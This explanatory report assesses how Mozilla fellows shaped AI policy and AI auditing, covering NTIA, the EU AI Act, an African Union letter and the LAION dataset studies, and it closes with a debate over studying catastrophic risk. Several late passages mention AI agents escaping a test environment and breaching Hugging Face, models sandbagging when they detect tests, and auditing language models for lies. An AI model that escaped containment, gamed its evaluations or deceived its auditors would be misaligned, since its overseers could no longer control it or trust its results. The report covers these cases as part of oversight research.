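The link through Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI audits, is much better documented. Mozilla funded her as a fellow from 2021 to 2023. NTIA received more than 1,440 public comments, including one from Open Source Audit Tooling, a Mozilla project that Raji led. Goodman cited that comment to support her argument that auditors must disclose an audit's scope and method so that others can understand and compare the results. She also cited two papers that Raji co-wrote, one of them on the need to train and accredit outside auditors. On her CV, Raji lists three policy comments and says that reports by NTIA and the European Commission cited two of them.

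The cases of Lyons, Kak and Davidson lack this kind of record, which shows that Goodman's team read a Mozilla fellow's work and used it on a relevant point. Goodman might have made the same recommendations without it, since she cited another commenter for the same point about disclosure. Mozilla also shares credit for the research with Stanford, where Raji held a second fellowship from June 2022 and worked on proposals for regulating audits with Daniel Ho, a co-author of the paper on training and accreditation.

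Mozilla itself was lobbying the same department at the time. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group where Davidson had once worked, sent the commerce secretary a letter defending open AI models, with nearly 50 signatories (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla's staff ran that campaign and it concerned a separate question, so its results would not be evidence of the fellowship's influence.

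### What is left of the American agenda

Goodman meant her recommendations to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day Davidson left office. Congress has not passed a general requirement for independent audits of high-risk AI, and there is no national registry of them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept some federal support for testing AI, including guidelines for agencies that evaluate their own systems, but did not require companies to have outside audits.

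The agenda's guidance and research have therefore lasted better than the proposals that would have forced companies to act. Omaar's voluntary approach largely prevailed at the federal level. Some local rules remain, such as New York City's requirement that employers obtain independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the city passed that law in 2021, before Goodman began her work.

### Two fellows and the EU's AI Act

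Daniel Leufer and Karolina Iwańska both held Mozilla fellowships in 2019–20 and later worked on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The fellowship probably mattered much more for Leufer than for Iwańska.

Leufer was an academic philosopher when Mozilla placed him at Access Now, a digital rights organisation. There he created AI Myths, a website that corrects common misconceptions about AI, including that governments cannot regulate it and that voluntary ethics guidelines will be enough. Both issues were being debated in Brussels as the European Commission prepared its proposal for the AI Act. Access Now kept him on as a policy analyst, and he became one of its main voices on the Act. The fellowship plausibly changed his career, since he came from outside the field and it placed him in the organisation where he went on to do this work.

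Iwańska was already a lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns against surveillance. Her fellowship project dealt with online advertising and privacy. She began working on the AI Act in earnest later, at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Mozilla gave her time for research, but her jobs before and after the fellowship account more directly for her part in the campaign.

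One of the campaign's demands was a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk AI system, an organisation would have to work out whom it might harm, how, and what to do if the harm occurred. The Commission's draft of April 2021 put most duties on the companies that make AI systems and did not require the organisations using them to carry out this assessment. A welfare office could have bought an approved system and used it on claimants without examining how it affected their rights.

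In November 2021 more than 100 civil-society organisations called for a duty to carry out and publish an assessment before any high-risk use of AI. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, coordinated the statement, and Access Now, Panoptykon, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials and others helped draft it. The European Parliament included a broad version of this duty in its negotiating position of June 2023, and more than 100 academics urged the negotiators to keep it.

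The campaigners won part of what they wanted. The final law, adopted in 2024, requires the assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Private employers that use AI to choose between job applicants do not have to do one. Users must report the results to a regulator, but only public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, and entries on policing and migration are closed to the public.

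These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have therefore had little reason so far to produce the assessments the campaigners demanded.

It is impossible to say how much of this is due to Leufer. The 2021 statement was a joint text, and the idea was older than the campaign. EU data protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had recommended assessing AI's effects on rights in 2020. Access Now would surely have joined the campaign without him, though perhaps with less expertise.

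Other fellows worked on European law, with even less evidence that they affected it. Mozilla's review of its senior fellows reports that Amber Sinha published a full policy proposal on the AI Act, but Mozilla does not identify any provision that changed as a result. The same review credits Tarcízio Silva with proposing algorithmic impact assessments for Brazil's AI bill, with particular attention to racism, but does not report what legislators accepted. Mozilla's policy staff lobbied on the AI Act separately.

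### The letter to the African Union

Kristophina Shilongo, a senior fellow in tech policy, used her fellowship to study how the public could take part in making AI policy in Africa. She tried to put the idea into practice in 2024, when the African Union (AU) was preparing a continental AI strategy. The AU's governing bodies had asked officials to hurry. The AU held online consultations at short notice from 19 to 24 April and closed its comment form on 25 April. Communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June.

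Shilongo then produced an open letter with Irene Mwendwa of Pollicy, a Ugandan civic technology group, and Tabani Moyo of the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA). They sent it on 22 July, asking heads of state to adopt the strategy, the AU to press its members to carry out its existing data policy framework, and both to work more closely with civil society (MISA, *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government*, 2024).

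The letter came too late to change the strategy, which the AU's Executive Council had endorsed at a meeting in Accra on 18–19 July. The organisers had not asked for changes to its content, and they could still hope to influence how governments carried it out, since it is not binding. Three weeks after sending the letter, Shilongo and her co-authors wrote in an essay on Mozilla's website that they had received no reply.

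Some of the letter's signatories wrote to ask for a copy of the strategy, which meant they had backed a document they had not seen. The organisers accepted responsibility for "further normalising the lack of transparency" in AU policymaking. They also regretted the lack of international allies, since only Mozilla and the Tech Global Institute had offered support or engaged with them about the letter.

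The organisers assembled a coalition quickly. Nearly 45 organisations and individuals signed the letter, including content moderators and groups from French-speaking countries. One signatory, Chinasa Okolo, was a consulting expert on the strategy. Mozilla and a member of its policy staff also signed. MISA lists Shilongo only as a tech policy researcher, but the letter closely matches the subject of her fellowship.

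Shilongo became a Mozilla fellow again in 2025. In *Tech Governance in Africa will Grapple with the Same Old Problems*, she predicted that AI policymaking on the continent would become truly participatory that year. She thought the complexity of the problems would force governments to involve more people, and did not credit the letter.

### Grading the cases

The cases fall into three grades of evidence. A contribution is documented if a record ties a fellow's work during the fellowship to a policy document. It is plausible if the fellowship led to relevant work at the right time but no record shows that anyone used it. The rest are associations, in which a fellow later held a post or worked on a policy but little connects that to the fellowship. The fellows with the most powerful jobs have some of the weakest evidence that the fellowship contributed, because their influence came from offices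 for which they were already qualified.

| Case | Grade | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and the NTIA report | Documented contribution | A recommendation that Goodman's team changed because of the comment |
| Shilongo and the African Union letter | Documented contribution to the letter, with no known effect on the AU | A reply from the AU, or a longer consultation that officials traced to the letter |
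| Leufer and impact assessments in the AI Act | Plausible contribution | Drafts or negotiators' accounts that show his part |
| Sinha and the AI Act | Plausible contribution, but weak | An amendment that follows his proposal |
| Davidson and the NTIA report | Association | Agency papers that draw on his work as a fellow |
| Lyons and the Partnership on AI | Association | A law or standard based on her research at Mozilla |
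| Kak and the FTC | Association | FTC work on AI that draws on her fellowship |
| Iwańska and the AI Act | Association | A campaign demand that came from her advertising research |

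## What the fellows' audits found, and the dispute over which risks to study

The comment that Goodman's team cited grew out of Open Source Audit Tooling, a project Raji launched at Mozilla in February 2022 to find out which tools AI auditors had and which they lacked. In her launch statement, Raji wrote that she wanted tools to help auditors both measure a system's errors and get a response to their findings.

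Raji did her best-known audit before Mozilla funded her. In 2019, a year after a first audit of commercial face classifiers, she and Joy Buolamwini re-tested them and found that the companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The Online News Association's profile *Inioluwa Raji* describes her as a Mozilla fellow in December 2020, slightly earlier than her CV does, but still after the face study.

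### What auditors had and what they lacked

The project's main study is *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Its five authors included Raji and Abeba Birhane, both then affiliated with Mozilla. The team held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditors, at 24 organisations that included technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they also collected 390 tools, from software to checklists, and sorted them by audit stage.

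| Stage of the audit | What the tools are for | Tools found |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Deciding what to test a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Getting data or access through the company | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy, fairness and so on | 116 |
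| Communication | Presenting the results | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaigning for a response | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. A summary elsewhere in the paper puts most of the counts slightly higher. In both sets of figures, tools for setting standards and measuring performance outnumbered those for discovering harms, communicating results and campaigning by about five to one. Many of the standards tools were only statements of principle. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so auditors had no obvious place to look up earlier findings.

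Lack of access was among the problems auditors mentioned most. One, from a civil-society group, complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Some journalists preferred to collect a system's outputs without the company's cooperation, but the programs they wrote to do this kept breaking, and they feared legal action under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They had in mind a case from 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers.

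The team found interviewees through its own professional contacts and their referrals, so the interviews show what kinds of problems auditors have but not how common each one is. The researchers held 22 of the interviews in North America and five in Europe, and searched for tools in English. That leaves out most of the places where Mozilla now recruits, and conditions there look worse. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports only a handful of independent audits of deployed AI in the Global South over a decade, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

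The project also influenced how Mozilla spent its money. In 2023 the Mozilla Technology Fund awarded eight open-source audit projects up to $50,000 each, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI*, and members of Raji's team advised on the selection. The total, at most $400,000, was small for building the missing infrastructure, but few fellows have had a funding round built around their subject.

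A second paper from the same team, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), reviewed audits carried out inside and outside universities. Some had led to serious penalties, such as the British data regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) highlights the 2024 paper's warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without changing anything.

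### The captions in LAION

Birhane's main work as a senior fellow concerned LAION, a family of open datasets that pair images from the web with their captions. Developers used them to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In 2021, before Mozilla's senior fellowships in trustworthy AI existed, Birhane and two colleagues reported pornography and racist stereotypes among the images of LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million pairs. Birhane's work on the captions came out in 2023 under her Mozilla affiliation, and Mozilla lists it among its senior fellows' achievements.

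*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a belief held by many AI researchers, that a big enough dataset would dilute its own bad content. The study compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which is nearly six times larger. It sampled 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. A language program called pysentimiento then estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, that it targeted a person or group, and that it was aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

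The failure rate was 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a difference of 46 captions per 100,000. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "nearly 12%", is the relative change under cautious assumptions about sampling error. The absolute change is small, but believers in scale had predicted that the rate would fall. These rates imply about 1.2 million failed captions in LAION-400M and about eight million in LAION-2B-en.

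The measurement depends heavily on pysentimiento, which the team had not checked against different varieties of English or other programs. Some of its scores look wrong. A joke begging someone to burn a pair of trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, high enough to fail. Errors of this kind would affect both datasets, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either percentage.

The comparison does not establish that size caused the increase. LAION had also lowered the minimum score for how closely a caption must match its image, from 0.30 to 0.28, and the team suspected that the larger dataset drew on worse parts of the web. With only two datasets, they could not separate these explanations.

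Their finding about filters was more useful in practice. LAION's safety score was based only on the image. Among the pairs that passed this filter as safe, pysentimiento still rated 0.24% of the captions as probably hateful. Some were violent sexual descriptions attached to inoffensive pictures. A developer who wanted clean data would have to check the text as well.

An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), also tested models trained on the two datasets. Each model was shown photographs of faces and had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels. With the larger dataset, the tendency to choose "human being" fell by half, while the tendency to choose "criminal" doubled for Black women's faces and rose fivefold for Black men's. *DataComp* (2023), which also trained models on web data but blurred the faces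 in the images, found that its models gave human faces at most a 0.1% probability of being non-human. It used different labels, so this does not refute Birhane's result, but it suggests that developers' choices about data matter as well as the amount.

LAION took the datasets offline in December 2023 because researchers at Stanford had reported suspected images of child sexual abuse in them. By then, Birhane had been warning about the collection for two years.

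### What the two researchers did next

Birhane could audit LAION because anyone could download it. The leading companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't audit it the same way. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data. By March 2026 only four had done so, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

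Birhane founded that lab at Trinity College Dublin in 2024. Mozilla funded the study of the summaries through a research grant after her fellowship, and Birhane did not co-author the study. The lab's other backers include the MacArthur Foundation, which reports in *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity* that it has given $400,000 since 2024. The AI Accountability Lab's other listed publications from 2026 include an evaluation of AI companion apps and an analysis of the terms of use of generative AI services.

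Raji led the audit-tools project until 2025 and has since argued for testing AI where people use it. In a talk listed by Bay Area Science for February 2026, she proposed adding incident reports, simulations of real work and pilot experiments to the usual benchmark tests, with examples from health care and government. Her former co-author Ojewale, with Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, published open-source software that keeps a tamper-evident record of each change to a model and who approved it (*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026). An investigator could use the record to establish who was responsible for a failure, provided the company had kept it and would hand it over.

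Other researchers still rely on the two fellows' work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites both 2024 papers to support the point that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

### The subjects Mozilla asks for

The Mozilla Foundation's 2026 call for fellows lists six subjects: user privacy, auditing AI systems, climate justice, protecting creators, democratising data and open infrastructure. It does not list catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. None of the seven host organisations asked for help with catastrophic risk.

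Mozilla also invited nominations outside the six subjects, and a project on catastrophic risk could have qualified under "Auditing AI Systems". The Mozilla Foundation describes Raji's project as extending audits to security and "other safety issues". But the subjects a funder names influence what applicants propose, and the fellows' best-known AI research concerns bias, hateful content and access for auditors. The objection that this focus leaves out the largest danger is part of a wider dispute over research on present harms, and it applies to the fellowship because of the subjects Mozilla chose.

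### The argument from the size of the loss

One argument for studying catastrophic risk is that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. Someone who thinks such an event is unlikely could therefore still want a funder of AI accountability to spend some of its money studying the risk.

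The harm would also be irreversible. Accountability usually works by correcting faults once they appear, but nobody could impose a correction after a permanent loss of human control, so the testing has to happen beforehand.

Events in 2026 made this case harder to dismiss. Warnings from inside the AI industry drew press coverage, and autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was not catastrophic, but the testing environment was supposed to contain the agents.

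Methods designed for narrower systems may also fail on these models. Some language models, unlike hiring tools, can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The newer field meant to deal with such problems is still immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, vary widely in access and rigour, and that companies often update a system without letting them re-examine it. A fellowship with ten years' experience of placing technologists in public-interest work could help supply the people this field lacks.

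The argument's main weakness is that nobody can measure the probability the arithmetic depends on. It is also unclear how much one fellow could reduce the risk in twelve months, probably without access to the most capable models.

### The argument from harm already done

Researchers can measure present harms and sometimes the remedy too. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

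People harmed in these ways often have little power to challenge a hospital, an employer or the police. They need help now, and a fellow can plausibly finish a project for them within a year. If funders wait until the larger danger is settled, the harm to these people will continue in the meantime.

Some advocates go further and argue that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who has written several papers with Raji, accused the companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour instead of facing liability under existing law. The journalist Amy Goodman (2026) reported her remarks in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

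The Pulitzer Center took a similar position when it introduced its new AI accountability fellows in September 2026. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and called for reporting on AI's "real and current impact". The Ford Foundation helps to fund both this programme and Mozilla's, and the Pulitzer Center planned to bring its fellows to the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona that October. These ties do not make the statement Mozilla's policy, but it shows how people in neighbouring programmes see the choice of which risks to study.

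A company can benefit from a true warning, so its motive does not settle whether the risk is real. Warnings also come from outside companies. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and Algorithm Audit, two groups that work on AI accountability, among its reviewers. Raji herself co-authored the 2025 edition.

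The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. If so, some of Mozilla's current work already reduces catastrophic risk, though the paper describes only possible mechanisms and doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

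### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts people from immediate harms in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of immediate harm or as a benefit, then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

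This is good evidence against the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that fear of extinction must crowd out concern about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go. Mozilla has ten fellowship places, so each fellow working on catastrophic risk means one fewer working on something else.

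To find out whether talk of extinction has shifted funding, someone would have to compare funders' grants before and after such talk became prominent, and allow for everything else that changed. This is difficult because investment in AI and alarm about it may have risen together without one causing the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success set off both. The same paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

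### Access to the systems

Both sides need outsiders to be able to test companies' AI systems. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies had made few firm promises to allow this. Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI had promised outside tests of its safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not committed to independent audits.

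The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was just as limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The auditors Raji's team interviewed had complained of similar treatment years earlier, when they were investigating advertising and social media.

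Goyal and his co-authors also measured how much access auditors need, using simulations where they already knew the right answers. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see inside the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than inside access when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' results across 1,650 simple classifiers. Inside access was decisive for detecting a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. It also helped the auditor detect lies by four large language models, but more access did not always improve the results for kinds of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

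If these results hold for real systems, an outsider could audit a model for fairness reasonably well by querying it many times, without seeing how it works inside, as many accountability researchers already do. An auditor checking for deception would need much more from the company. Goyal and colleagues did not test for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon.

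Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in November 2026 that outside testing alone would not make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Raji's team had reached a similar conclusion about narrower systems when it found hundreds of tools for testing AI but very few for making anyone act on the results.

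A bias audit reveals little about whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The auditor compares averages over many ordinary cases, and a model that treats every group equally could still be able to plan a cyberattack. Testing for that ability means finding out whether the model can plan an attack even once, given good tools and an expert's help. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, the tester may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

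Some of the methods could still carry over. Birhane's team sampled a dataset, ran a classifier over it and checked what the filter had missed. An auditor with access to a model's training data could use the same method to check a developer's claim to have removed instructions for making pathogens. The auditor could report whether the instructions were gone, but not whether the model could work them out from the remaining biology.
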